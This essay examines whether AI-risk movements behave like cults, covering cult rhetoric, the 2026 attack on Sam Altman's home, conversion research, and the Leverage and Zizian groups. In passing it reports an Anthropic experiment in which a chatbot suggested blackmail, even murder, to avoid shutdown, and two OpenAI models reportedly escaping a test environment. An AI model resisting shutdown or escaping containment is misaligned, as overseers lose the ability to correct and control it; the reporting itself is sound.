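Paul Olson came closer to testing the word "cult" itself in *The public perception of "cults" and "new religious movements"* (2006). The website Big Think reports that he asked about 2,400 randomly selected Nebraskans how they would feel if a neighbour joined a cult or a new Christian church. More than 80 per cent said they would be uncomfortable about the cult, compared with 6.1 per cent about the church. Many Nebraskans would find the word "Christian" reassuring, however, so "new religious movement" makes a fairer comparison. Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024)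 report in *'Cult' rhetoric in the twenty-first century* that Olson's respondents also viewed "cult" more negatively than that phrase.

Thomas and Graham-Hyde got a similar result from a 2021 survey with more than 2,000 responses. Respondents saw "cult" and "brainwashing" as negative words, and "new religious movement" as more neutral but less familiar. The survey was advertised on social media, so the respondents were not a random sample. One defined a new religious movement as "literally the same as a Cult", which suggests that the polite term would soon pick up the same associations if more people used it.

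Calling a group a cult can also suggest that its members were brainwashed into their beliefs. Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* cites a survey of 383 people in Nevada, 30 per cent of whom agreed that it takes brainwashing to make someone join a religious cult. In a survey of 1,000 New Yorkers that asked a similar question, 43 per cent agreed. To someone who believes this, calling effective altruists a cult implies that they did not reach their views by thinking about AI, so there is no need to examine their reasons.

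None of these studies tested the effect of applying the word "cult" to people who warn about AI, and Olson's Nebraskans were judging a neighbour's choice of group rather than the group's claims. An experiment could give everyone the same warning but introduce the speaker as a computer scientist to some participants, an effective altruist to others and a member of a "doomsday cult" to the rest. It would need to ask separately what participants thought of the speaker and how likely they thought the danger was, because a person can dislike a group and still accept part of what it says.

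Cult language may well affect beliefs about AI less than it affects attitudes to neighbours. Most Nebraskans presumably had no other information about the imaginary cult next door, whereas Americans hear about AI from many people, including Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies. Many also know which politicians use the word "cult", and may discount or embrace it for that reason.

The polls can't show whether religious or cult language changes what people think about AI risk. Attacks on "doomers" may help explain why conservatives, unlike liberals, did not grow more worried about extinction, but President Trump's enthusiasm for AI would have had the same effect. Shyam Sankar also made his "doomsday cult" remark only in mid-September 2026.

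People have also used cult language in disputes about other dangers. Thomas and Graham-Hyde found commenters under the advertisements for their survey using it to dismiss people who thought that COVID-19 was dangerous and that governments needed to act. The virus was dangerous, and anyone persuaded otherwise by this language would have learned nothing from it about the disease.

### Does apocalyptic rhetoric lead to violence?

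On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, setting fire to a gate but hurting nobody. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack and of going to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatening to burn it down, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026).

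The evidence about his beliefs is fairly strong. Court filings describe writings that express hatred of AI and warn of "impending extinction". Prosecutors say a document he carried threatened Altman, named other targets and encouraged readers to continue his work, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). Before the attack, he had told the makers of the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI would probably end the human race.

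His state of mind is in dispute. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was having a mental health crisis and did not want to harm anyone, and his parents say his mental health problems had begun recently. El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026) reports that an FBI official called the attack planned and targeted, while Ward called it a property crime at most. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were looking for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

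Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, treats the case as part of a trend and argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and come to see extreme acts as justified. Abrams's other examples are Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who sent bombs for nearly twenty years to bring down industrial society; the Zizians, a group linked to six deaths and led by someone who came out of the rationalist community; the Islamic State; and white supremacists who attack infrastructure to hasten society's collapse. In each case, a belief about a coming catastrophe or transformation helped justify violence.

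But Abrams has chosen only cases that ended in violence. The article also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times, and almost none of those people have attacked anyone. Tens of millions of Americans also think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity. If this belief often led to violence, there would be far more attacks than Abrams can list.

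Rhetoric could still be dangerous if it led only one listener in ten million to commit murder. The Moreno-Gama case is a reason to take that possibility seriously because, if the prosecutors are right, fear of extinction gave him a target and a justification. But one case can't show how often this happens, or whether he would have done the same after hearing calmer warnings. A young man in a mental health crisis might have seized on another cause, or on none. To estimate the effect of the language, researchers would have to compare many people who had heard this rhetoric with similar people who had not, which would be very hard because attacks are so rare.

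Altman pointed to a different influence. In a blog post after the attack, he shared a photograph of his husband and young son, hoping to evoke some empathy, and suggested that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker earlier that week might have played a part. He also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". The profile is unlikely to explain why Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco, since by Maxwell's account he had checked into a hotel there by 6 April, the Monday of that week. It could conceivably have affected what he did once he was there.

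Ward says her client had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. The main campaigners also ask for peaceful measures. Killing one executive would not bring about the international halt that Yudkowsky's institute wants, because OpenAI would appoint another and its competitors would carry on. But a person can misread a movement's aims, and someone who expects to die soon may be driven more by despair than by strategy.

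Industry leaders, as well as campaigners, use alarming language about AI. Abrams mostly blames the industry leaders, and quotes Altman telling a Senate hearing that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Altman also signed the industry leaders' 2023 statement on AI risk, so if such statements inspired the attack on his home, they included some of his own.

Abrams wants these leaders to keep disclosing risks but to avoid "doomerism" and stick to facts. The examples show how hard it is to draw that line. Abrams presents an Anthropic blog post about losing control of AI as part of the apocalyptic talk, but holds up Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a model of sobriety. Companies can stop talking about Armageddon, but a researcher who honestly puts the chance of human extinction at one in ten will frighten some people even if he says it calmly.

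## How do technology movements gain followers?

Tens of millions of Americans think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity, but very few of them have joined a movement that tries to prevent it. Sociologists of religion have spent decades studying how people go from agreeing with a group's ideas to joining it. They have found that many recruits make friends with members first and come to share the beliefs later.

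### Friends before beliefs

In 1959 a Korean missionary arrived in the Pacific Northwest to announce that God would restore the world to the conditions of the Garden of Eden by 1967. Five years later she had more than 150 followers. The group was the early American following of the Unification Church, though Lofland and Stark (1965) disguised its name in *Becoming a World-Saver*. They observed it from early 1962 and interviewed converts, their families and people who had looked into the group without joining. They concluded that a convert had to meet seven conditions, each of which narrowed the pool of possible recruits.

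1. The person had felt acute frustration for a long time. One convert thought of himself as an inventor and intellectual but had failed at college twice.
2. The person saw problems in religious terms. People who blamed their troubles on psychology or politics did not convert. One former soldier went back and forth between the group's headquarters and a psychiatric ward, unable to decide which explanation to accept.
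3. Ordinary churches had disappointed the person, who was now looking for another religious answer.
4. The person had reached a turning point, such as a move, the loss of a job, or finishing or failing a course of study.
5. The person formed a bond with at least one member, or already had one.
6. Nobody outside the group was close enough to hold the person back. A newly married student who had begun to believe left in tears for his wife's sake, though he still thought the message was probably true.
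7. The person had daily contact with committed members, usually by moving in with them.

People who met every condition for conversion except daily contact with members believed the message but did little about it. Lofland and Stark called them "verbal converts", as opposed to the "total converts" who gave the group their wages and spare time. By this standard, most Americans who tell pollsters they fear AI are verbal converts at most.

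Several recruits grew attached to the missionary while they still found her message hard to believe. One graduate student had already entrusted his life to her but was still working through his intellectual objections weeks later. The first converts also knew one another. The missionary befriended a housewife, and two of the housewife's neighbours followed, then one neighbour's husband and a man he worked with. Lofland and Stark described the final step as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

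The model as a whole has not held up well. It fits all 15 converts for whom Lofland and Stark had full information, but they built it from those same people. Converts also like to describe how terrible their lives were before converting, which makes their accounts of past frustration hard to rely on. Snow and Phillips tested the model on members of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement, and criticised it in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*. Greil and Rudy examined ten case studies and rejected several of the model's conditions in *What Have We Learned from Process Models*. The original paper suggested the model as a starting point for studying other groups, but according to Breschel, Lofland later said he had not meant it for wider use.

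There is much more evidence that people join through a bond with a member. In 1980 Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge published figures on how Mormons gained converts. Missionaries who knocked on strangers' doors succeeded about once in a thousand attempts. The success rate was 7 or 8 per cent when a Mormon had suggested the contact, and close to 50 per cent when a Mormon friend or relative invited the person home to meet the missionaries. Someone who accepts such an invitation is probably curious already, so friendship doesn't explain the whole difference. But Mormons seem to have thought friendship important. *Networks and Religion* (2014) describes written advice to members to form friendships first and bring up their religion only later.

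Personal ties also keep people in a movement. Everton's review *Networks and Religion* gives figures from Stark and Bainbridge's study of a group that was certain the world was about to end. Among members who were close relatives of the leaders, 14 per cent left, compared with two-thirds of those with no relatives in the group.

In *Social Networks and Social Movements*, Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980) combined existing research with two sources of their own and found that political movements, like religious ones, recruited mainly through friends and family. The one exception among the groups they studied was the Hare Krishnas, who made members cut all outside ties and so had no outside friends to recruit. They also found that a susceptible personality only partly explains why some people join a movement and others do not. It also matters a great deal whether people meet members, get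 on with them, and are free to take part.

Recruitment through friends does not mark a group as religious. Everton cites a study of the global jihadist movement in which 83 per cent of recruits had joined through a social tie, but he also cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter's finding that people often get their jobs through acquaintances. Even if every effective altruist had joined because of a friend, the movement would share that trait with trade unions as well as the Mormon church, and the friends could still be right.

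Lewis (2014), in *Sects & Stats*, found that social networks were not always the main way converts first came across new religions, and that the main route could change as a movement developed. He argues that researchers had missed this partly because they usually study a group at a single point in its history. Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*, accept that protest spreads mainly through personal networks, but note that organisations and news coverage also bring people in.

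### Rockets, space colonies and tiny machines

A new movement's first followers cannot join through friends who already belong. *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited* (Bainbridge, 2002) traces the growth of the spaceflight movement, whose enthusiasts began by reading. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia, Robert Goddard in America and Hermann Oberth in the German-speaking world worked out the main ideas separately. Their readers made contact with one another, chiefly through publications, and then founded small clubs in Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Wernher von Braun and Sergei Korolev won the support of the German and Soviet governments by offering them weapons, and national space programmes finally absorbed the movement.

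Some historians give more of the credit for spaceflight to the German military and to the Soviet state's faith in technology. Bainbridge replies that these came later and that the movement was crucial at the beginning. He is not neutral, since he wants a new movement to take humanity to the stars and proposes to start by storing human personalities in a database. But his account fits the fact that a few committed people with access to governments achieved spaceflight without a large popular following. In 1973, soon after the last Moon landing, 7.8 per cent of Americans wanted to spend more on space and 61.4 per cent wanted to spend less.

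The historian Patrick McCray describes two later movements in his book *The Visioneers*. The first began with Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who designed orbiting cities and lectured about them at universities. According to Reason's *The Conquest of the Future*, a review of the book, O'Neill got a cover story in *Physics Today* in 1974, and a small conference at Princeton made the front page of The New York Times. Television appearances and a bestseller followed. His admirers started the L5 Society, named after a point near the Moon's orbit where a colony could hold a stable position. They looked for converts at science-fiction conventions and wrote songs about life in space. By 1981 the society had 4,000 members, mostly educated white men.

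Eric Drexler had worked with O'Neill as a student and sat on the L5 Society's board. He then turned to nanotechnology, by which he meant machines small enough to build almost anything molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. In 1986 he published a popular book, *Engines of Creation*, and started the Foresight Institute near the money of Silicon Valley. His ideas made the cover of *Omni*, a science magazine whose monthly sales had exceeded a million copies earlier in the decade. Drexler could draw on an audience that O'Neill and the science-fiction magazines had already gathered, and some people supported both men.

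Neither man kept official support for long. NASA paid for some studies of O'Neill's ideas, but UC Santa Barbara, McCray's university, says the government came to see space colonies as a fantasy and refused to fund them. In 2003 Congress passed a law to fund nanotechnology, but the money went to modest advances in chemistry and physics, and by 2006 one physicist called Drexler "the name that can't be spoken in polite society". Their influence lasted longer among enthusiasts. Reason's reviewer traces much of private spaceflight to O'Neill, and McCray thinks modern transhumanism and the idea of the singularity grew out of both men's refusal to accept limits.

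### Books about intelligent machines

Geraci, who compared the predictions of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with ancient apocalyptic texts, argues that the predictions reached the public mainly through popular science books, helped by novels and magazines. Moravec first wrote about uploading in 1978, in the science-fiction magazine *Analog*. By 2009, *Rolling Stone* had profiled Kurzweil, a film about his life had sold out at the Tribeca Film Festival, and Congress had invited him to speak in favour of funding nanotechnology.

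Even hostile fiction could help a technology movement gain followers. In the novels of Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow, uploaded minds become currency or are mixed up in a murder, but Geraci thinks such stories still make uploading familiar to readers. The cryonics pioneer Robert Ettinger had hoped for a similar effect, writing that poets and novelists might help create demand for a "superman".

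Kurzweil's ideas also gained an institution, Singularity University, which opened at a NASA research park in California with money from Google and several entrepreneurs and used his books as textbooks. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. This shows that the name had become respectable, but it is weak evidence of how many applicants believed in the singularity, since they may have wanted to meet investors as much as to prepare for it.

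Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts has a similar limit. Thirty per cent of respondents had read at least one book of the kind he calls Apocalyptic AI, mostly by Moravec or Kurzweil. But he advertised the survey on a robotics website and elsewhere, so keen readers may have been more likely to answer, and people who have read a book may disagree with it. He also cites a 2008 special report on the singularity as a sign of growth. It appeared in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine with a circulation of more than 385,000, but most contributors to the report thought the singularity very distant or impossible. His evidence best shows how widely the ideas spread.

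A book's effect can also fade quickly. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* set off a public debate about whether machines could really think, but *A Brief History of a Short Hype* describes the excitement as brief. To last, a movement needs somewhere for interested readers to go next. O'Neill's readers had the L5 Society, and people interested in AI had the Extropians' email list and later LessWrong. An online forum also makes recruitment less dependent on friendship, because someone can read it for years before meeting another member.

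Stark argued in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History* that a movement whose members mainly befriend isolated people will grow very slowly, because those people have few friends to bring in. A forum may reach isolated people more easily than a missionary can, but they will still bring in few others unless they make new friends through the forum.

### Effective altruism, careers and paid videos

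Effective altruism has found many of its followers in American technology companies and on Wall Street over the past 15 years. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman told AFP, in a primer published by The Standard, that the movement is easier to sell to people who make decisions based on data. Engineers, programmers and entrepreneurs may therefore find it more attractive than humanities graduates do. This is a plausible explanation of its appeal, but it doesn't show whether a typical engineer first learned of the movement from a book or a colleague.

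Personal ties are easy to find among the movement's best-known figures. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky is Dario Amodei's brother-in-law and former roommate. William MacAskill reportedly put Sam Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk. But prominent people in any industry tend to know one another, and journalists pay more attention to their friendships than to those of ordinary members who give a tenth of their salary to charity.

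The movement also offered people work. Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on grants and organisations that urged elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The spending produced a supply of trained people who took jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

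Two of Lofland and Stark's conditions fit this route quite well. A graduate choosing a first job is at a turning point, and a job in AI safety brings daily contact with committed colleagues, but the same is true of a graduate who joins a bank. A salary also attracts people who care little about the cause, so the number of people working in AI safety is a poor measure of the number of believers. Whether contact with committed colleagues turns into control over members' lives depends on the group.

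More recently, campaigners have tried to reach the general public. ControlAI, a British organisation that warns about superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid an established creator to collaborate on got 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. ControlAI had paid to reach people who already trusted those creators. Mormon missionaries similarly have more success when they meet people in a friend's home than when they knock on strangers' doors.

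The comparison is limited because Green's viewers are not his friends and he does not fully share ControlAI's beliefs. He told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. Watching a video also requires much less of a person than converting. If the *SciShow* episode had recruited one viewer in a thousand, the rate at which Mormon missionaries succeeded door to door, it would have gained 1,800 recruits. Nobody has published the actual number.

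Other organisations pay creators directly. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen of them for eight weeks, on condition that 60 per cent of what they made in that time dealt with AI's effects on society. They included former climate activists and a woman who talks mainly about jobs to an audience in Britain, America and East Africa. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. Much of this material is not about extinction, and some of the creators mostly post about other things.

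A video's presentation makes a large difference to how many people watch it. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in the research paper. The video then reached 10 million views. Its evidence about AI was the same under both titles, so the change of word drew the extra viewers.

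Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research organisation, struck up conversations with strangers in bars, airports and taxis. He found that technical terms meant nothing to them, but that "I think we might all die" made them want to hear more. Ladish grew up as a Seventh-day Adventist, in a church that expects Christ's return, and is no longer religious. Salesmen and political canvassers also talk to strangers, and the people Ladish met had asked him to explain himself, though a critic might see a missionary's habits in his approach.

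The campaigners' opponents also spend heavily. Political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, thinks money from both sides has polarised the field and distracted policymakers from civil rights.

### Why did Jacob Coxon's warning spread?

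Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic in September 2026 passed 100 million views within days, far more than any paid video. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares it with earlier warnings, often from more senior people. Jan Leike's "nearly identical" post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". His warning got roughly 1 million views in 48 hours.

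Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the industry. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, people were still marvelling at ChatGPT, and data centres were not yet a political issue. In February and March 2026, American opinion on data centres moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 64 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity bills. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to restrict it over the summer.

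This explains why Coxon reached more people than Leike. It explains less well why he reached more than Sharma, who resigned just as opinion was turning, and it does not explain why an open letter of July 2026 made news but had far less effect than Coxon. Data centres were already unpopular when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed the letter. They asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, soon after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment.

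Coxon's language was much blunter than the letter's, and he had given up a job. His former colleagues also backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI systems to their intended goals, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Their support made it harder for the company to dismiss him as a disgruntled employee. The attention may have partly caused that support, since people are more likely to comment on a post that many others are already discussing.

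Chance may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, so others hear it more often. Something as trivial as the time of day or which accounts share a post first can start a cascade. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so Coxon's 100 million views and Sharma's smaller audience are no evidence of whether either was right.

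With only one such case, explanations found afterwards are hard to test. Most likely, hostility to the industry made a huge response possible, and Coxon's story, his colleagues' support and some luck made his warning the one that got it. Professional publicity may have helped with the press coverage, but many posts with professional publicity get little attention.

It is also unclear how many followers he won. View counts include people who came to mock him, and Americans' opinion of AI's effect on society barely changed between August and September. Politicians reacted more strongly. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" development. As with spaceflight, a warning may change what governments do without bringing many people into a movement.

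### Did people join because AI improved?

All these explanations leave out an obvious alternative. More people may have joined because AI became much more powerful, which made the warnings more believable.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of growth. If people mostly join through friends, a movement should grow gradually, in clusters around existing members, whether or not the technology improves. If books and videos matter most, interest should jump after a successful one and then fall back. If donors are responsible, growth should follow their donations and be concentrated in the kinds of work they fund. If people are responding to better AI, interest should rise after striking advances, even among people who have no friends in the movement and have not read its books.

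The early history does not fit the last prediction. Yudkowsky's institute, LessWrong and the public excitement over Kurzweil all came before AI could converse well. Drexler gained a following although nobody had built the molecular machines he proposed. Networks and books can evidently sustain a technology movement for years, even when the technology can do very little.

Spaceflight is better evidence that technical progress attracts followers. Michaud (1986) thought the Space Shuttle was a major reason that American groups promoting space travel multiplied between 1977 and 1981. NASA first showed it to the public in September 1976, tested it in the air in August 1977 and launched it in April 1981, and each event encouraged the movement. But he also credited, among other causes, a general boom in citizens' groups and a generation that had grown up watching astronauts on television. O'Neill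 had also become famous before the Shuttle flew, so enthusiasts were responding to what they expected of the technology. His proposed colonies depended on the frequent, cheap launches that the Shuttle was supposed to provide, but according to The Space Review, it never provided them.

The clearest evidence that progress in AI changed minds comes from Hinton, who told The New York Times in 2023 that he had once thought general AI was decades away and had shortened his estimate. He is only one person, but his shift should be especially hard to explain by the influence of friends and donors, because he is a veteran researcher with no roots in effective altruism.

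Between 2023 and 2026, American liberals became more worried about extinction from AI, but conservatives did not, even though both groups saw the same advances. The technology's progress can therefore explain at most part of the increase in worry.

Employees of AI companies are the hardest group to interpret. They see new models before anyone else, which gives them a good reason to change their minds if the models are alarming. They also work beside the people most likely to persuade them, in some cases at companies that early donors to AI safety helped fund. The 1,100 signatures on the July letter would be expected whether better AI or their colleagues had convinced them. To separate these influences, researchers would have to follow employees from before they were hired and record both what they saw and whom they knew.

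These explanations can work together. According to a study of jihadist recruits that Everton cites, anger at American policy may have made more people open to joining, but generally only those who knew a member joined. Advances in AI may likewise have made many more people willing to listen, while friends, jobs and forums determined which of them became effective altruists or rationalists and which only expressed worry in polls.

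## Have any of these groups become religions or cults?

A few technological futurists have founded churches. Others ended up in small groups that former members describe as abusive, and prosecutors accuse people connected with one of them of murder. The churches have little to do with these groups, which are what critics usually mean when they say futurists behave like a cult.

### Churches of technology

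Anthony Levandowski, an American engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, founded Way of the Future, a non-profit religious corporation, in California in 2015. It had tax-exempt status and aimed to help bring about "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He thought people could reasonably regard a superintelligence as a deity, and that worshipping it would help them live in harmony with machines.

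He closed the church in 2021 and gave its funds, about $170,000, to a civil rights organisation. The sum had not changed since 2017, so the church probably had few donors and did very little. He reopened it in 2023 and said that "a couple thousand people" wanted a spiritual connection with AI through it, which is his own figure. Some commentators wondered whether Way of the Future was a parody or a way to save tax. Even if it was sincere, its registration as a church does not show that it had a congregation.

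Terasem has more of the substance of a religion. Martine Rothblatt, who founded the satellite radio company Sirius, started Terasem with her wife Bina in the early 2000s. Its followers believe that life has a purpose, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential. They store "mindfiles", digital records of their memories and opinions, hoping that future software will turn these into conscious copies of them. The Italian physicist Giulio Prisco started the Turing Church, a looser group that meets mostly online. He hopes, much as Nikolai Fedorov did, that a future civilisation will use science to raise the dead.

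The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, is not a separate church, and many of its members belong to the Mormon church. It had hundreds of members in the 2010s. Reliable membership figures for Terasem and the Turing Church are hard to find, but neither seems to be large.

Some transhumanists have founded religions, but few seem to have wanted one. When James Hughes surveyed members of the World Transhumanist Association in the 2000s, nearly two-thirds described themselves as atheist, agnostic or otherwise secular, and about a quarter as religious or spiritual. More than 80 per cent of American adults named a religion at about that time, although the association drew its members from many countries. The association's religious members came from many traditions, including Protestantism, Buddhism and paganism, so most had apparently kept or adopted an older faith rather than joined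 a new one built around machines.

### Leverage Research and the Zizians

Much of what outsiders know about abusive groups near the rationalists comes from *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), for which Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people who had been close to such groups. The interviewees included former partners of Brennan's and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. They probably spoke more freely to Brennan than they would have to a stranger, but someone so close to the subject may find it hard to judge.

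Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of which seem to have harmed nobody. Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, did cause harm. Its leader, an alleged rapist, taught that people make all their choices for hidden selfish reasons. One former member thought this teaching did more damage than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because learning to trust people again took a long time.

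Leverage Research was an organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers diagrammed one another's beliefs and goals to resolve their mental problems. When the theory proved incomplete, they turned to massage-like "bodywork" and came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Many researchers later took the occult seriously, and the organisation broke into factions that fought one another with rituals. In 2021, Zoe Curzi, a former member, published an account of the harm she said the organisation had done her.

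Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists around Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz. WTOP News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) describes them as young, highly intelligent computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI. The group has no former members who could describe its internal life, so Brennan calls any account of it speculative.

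The best-known criteria for coercive groups come from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he drew on interviews with people who had gone through political re-education in Communist China to describe eight features of the environments where it took place. Clinicians later applied his list to cults. The following comparison of Leverage and the Zizians with that list relies mostly on Brennan's interviews.

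1. The group controls what members hear and whom they see. Leverage researchers lived together, mostly dated and socialised within the group, and relied on it for food, therapy and even their mail. Research teams also kept their work secret from one another. Zizians tended to cut off old friends and disappear from the internet for months.
2. Leaders stage experiences that seem spontaneous and appear to prove a higher purpose. Leverage researchers felt the effects of "demons", but there is no good evidence that anyone staged them. Zizians practised a form of meditation meant to put half the brain to sleep. Whether LaSota used it to influence people is unknown.
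3. Members must strive for an impossible purity and feel guilty when they fall short. Someone familiar with the Zizians said that the enormous stakes they saw in every action could make a person obsessed with being bad. Leverage researchers were more concerned with psychological faults than with sins.
4. Members confess. Leverage fits this very well. In "belief reporting", people firmly resolved to tell the truth and then stated what they "really" believed, and some "debugging" sessions lasted six hours or more. Little is known about confession among the Zizians.
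5. The doctrine is beyond question. Leverage gave up its claim to a complete theory when the theory failed, which counts in its favour. Zizians argued in public for an unusual theory of how to make decisions and kept to it for years.
6. The group has a private language that discourages thought. Both groups had plenty of jargon, but so do dentists.
7. Doctrine overrides a member's own experience. A Leverage researcher who "reported" not loving a partner might end the relationship, even if the feeling was only passing irritation. Among the Zizians, the decision theory may have overridden even the wish to stay alive.
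8. The group decides who has a right to exist. Nobody has accused Leverage of anything like this, and it was reluctant even to fire people. The accusations against Zizians include murder, but at least one of the alleged killings had a possible ordinary motive, since the victim was the main witness in a criminal case against members.

Leverage seems to have been a high-control group for some of its teams and an odd but tolerable workplace for others. The Zizians probably match more of the list, but the evidence about them comes mostly from estranged acquaintances and prosecutors.

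Neither group fits the popular picture of a cult with one manipulative leader. The sociologist Janja Lalich, who once belonged to a controlling Marxist party, makes charismatic authority one of the four main elements of a cult. But people who had been at Leverage told Brennan that there was no single wrongdoer, and that in the worst teams everyone was both victim and perpetrator. A trainer who broke someone down in a marathon session might herself be unable to sleep because of panic attacks after going through one. In the Zizians' case, a man accused of killing on the group's behalf seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog.

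### The Zizian prosecutions

News reports usually link the Zizians to six deaths, but not all of these are alleged murders by Zizians. Two of the dead belonged to the group. One died during an attack on Curtis Lind, a California landlord, in 2022, and a border agent shot the other, Felix Bauckholt, in Vermont in January 2025. The other four were Lind, who was killed three days before the Vermont shooting; David Maland, a Border Patrol agent; and Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of a member.

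In February 2026, seven people with ties to the group were in jail in three states and none had stood trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland, and federal prosecutors want the death penalty. Maximilian Snyder is charged with killing Lind, and two others are charged over the earlier attack on him.

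In June, a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents on New Year's Eve 2022. He admitted that he had no "smoking gun" (WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*). His evidence includes shell casings from her backyard in Vermont that match those at the scene, and a recording from outside the house in which someone says "Mom". Investigators also say they found her list of mistakes, such as leaving the casings behind (PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing*, 2026). Zajko had denied the killings in a 20-page letter that her lawyer released in April 2025 (CBS News' *Daughter with ties to cultlike group charged in parents' murder in Pennsylvania*).

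No prosecutor has charged LaSota with any of the killings (Moise (2026), *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*). She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing guns and ammunition as a fugitive, and could get up to 15 years in prison. At a hearing on 12 November 2026, she chose to defend herself, although the judge told her it would be a big mistake (Fenton (2026), *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*). Maryland had suspended its own firearms case against her in August, and Daniel Blank, whom police arrested with her and Zajko in 2025, has been free on bond since February, according to Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, a report on a partisan conservative site.

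These trials may never settle whether the Zizians are a cult, because a jury in a gun case does not have to decide whether the defendant controlled her friends. At a hearing in January, LaSota, Zajko and Blank asked to prepare their defence together, and all three denied needing protection from one another. Both loyal friends and people under someone's control would say that.

### Why did such groups form around the rationalists?

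Brennan's explanation begins with the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog posts on how to think more rationally. The posts seem to promise that readers who learn to think well can solve their own problems and join a small elite that shapes humanity's future. That promise attracts some people who want an authority to perfect them and then give them a part in a grand plan. Many of those who ended up in the worst groups were mentally ill, unemployed, or cut off from their families, which made it harder to leave.

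Rationalists also admire people who "take ideas seriously", meaning that they act on everything a belief implies. This is riskier for people who distrust conventional experts. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who knew people in both groups, told Brennan that rationalists do turn to others to think for them, "but not to the typical authorities".

Fear of extinction adds to the pressure. To people who believe AI is about to kill everyone, nursing or writing novels can seem pointless, but few people have the skills to work on AI safety. Some who lack them attach themselves to any project that might help. Others spend enormous amounts of time trying to repair their own minds first, so that they can be useful. One person described tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign of future disloyalty.

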